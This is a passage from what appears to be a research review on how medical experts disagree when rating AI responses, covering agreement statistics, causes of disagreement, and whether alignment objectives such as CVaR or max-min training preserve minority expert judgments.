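Other medical studies found a similar range. Physicians scoring clinical cases in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) agreed 77 percent of the time on one task and 88 percent on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses. Their kappa was 0.80 for how much a response soothed the user and 0.40 for how much it endorsed the user's view.

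Experts do not reliably agree about safety. Jafari and colleagues found that their three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm and least about responses on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Yet clinicians in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) agreed more about which response was safer than about which they preferred overall. The results may differ because the psychiatrists scored responses while the clinicians compared them, and differences in strictness affect scores but not comparisons.

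### Errors, alternatives and warnings

The HealthBench data offer one clue about why physicians disagree. A separate group process had labelled some prompts by whether they lacked information or involved real medical uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the rates of disagreement:

| Type of prompt | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
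| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more when medicine had no settled answer than when it did. They disagreed about twice as often when the prompt left out information, perhaps because each physician assumed something different. Both sides may then be right about different patients, and a policy could serve both by first asking for the missing information. But the labels explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has some other cause.

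Expert raters sometimes disagree about how explicit a response must be. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical responses. The difficult cases often involved broadly plausible responses that left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug. A dissenting physician in such a case may be pointing out an omission, which developers can fix without deciding between two treatments.

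Unclear instructions can also create disagreement. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three doctoral students, Nakamura, Tan and Yean, classified texts from 14 political-science studies. On one task, a clearer set of rules raised their alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had worked on the new rules together and reclassified the same texts, so some of the improvement may have come from that shared work. Clear instructions do not always remove disagreement, as the psychiatrists' scores showed.

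Raters' inconsistency with their own earlier judgments could account for much of the remaining disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. HealthBench has no repeat grades, so it can't be used to test this.

The questions came from study cards, and the German physicians could see the reference answers, so their dissenting judgments are more likely to be errors than dissenting judgments about treatment would be. But Philipp and colleagues allowed no discussion, so they did not learn whether any dissenter had noticed a fault in the reference answer. The radiology panels described earlier remain better evidence because their members discussed their disagreements.

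Expert disagreement is also hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas trained classifiers to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians. Classifiers using simple features such as length scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and those using numerical representations of the full text scored 0.485. They cite a score of 0.78 for a more structured task, grading eye disease from images. If a reward model cannot predict which medical responses will divide experts, applying CVaR to its predicted scores will not reliably protect the dissenters.

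### From opinion groups to experts

Few experiments with the alternative objectives have used real expert disagreement. MaxMin-RLHF used simulated raters, RVPO measured risk across scoring criteria, and TriAlign's social groups all needed the same correct answer. None of the three trained a policy on separately recorded expert judgments and measured how much of the minority's judgment the policy retained, so their results can't show whether CVaR, max-min or Nash training would preserve the judgments of the two dissenting specialists.

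Medical training data can also lose dissent before anyone chooses a training objective. *ClinAlign* (2026) asked three physicians to compare responses and took the majority vote as the preference. GPT-5.1 then drafted scoring criteria based on that vote. If one physician objected to the winning response, the criteria probably wouldn't reflect the objection.

Developers can still learn something about experts from the survey results, because the training algorithms don't depend on who supplied an answer. DPO treats an 80/20 split between specialists exactly as it treats one between voters. If training rewards one expert's preferred answer at a time, GRPO's updates should fade in the same way. The order of training stages should also matter, and a balanced set of comparisons should leave an existing preference in place.

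The effect sizes are less likely to carry over. Liu, Xu and colleagues had 25 examples for every covered question and only a few fixed options. A medical chatbot mostly faces questions that no expert has rated, and it writes its own responses, which can recommend one treatment, describe both or avoid the question. A score for agreement with either side would miss a good compromise such as reply C. The survey also had no correct answers, so it cannot show whether preserving a minority view would help or harm patients.

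In a direct test, a panel of experts would score the same replies, some of them twice, and researchers would record who gave each score. The panel would then discuss the dissenting judgments and sort them into likely errors, valid alternatives and warnings. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same scores, using expected reward, CVaR, max-min and Nash objectives, and draw many replies to each of several new prompts. If 20 percent of a model's replies to a prompt recommended the minority's treatment, a sample of 100 would estimate that share with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The experts would mark which replies recommend each treatment, which describe both fairly, and which repeat advice the panel had identified as dangerous.
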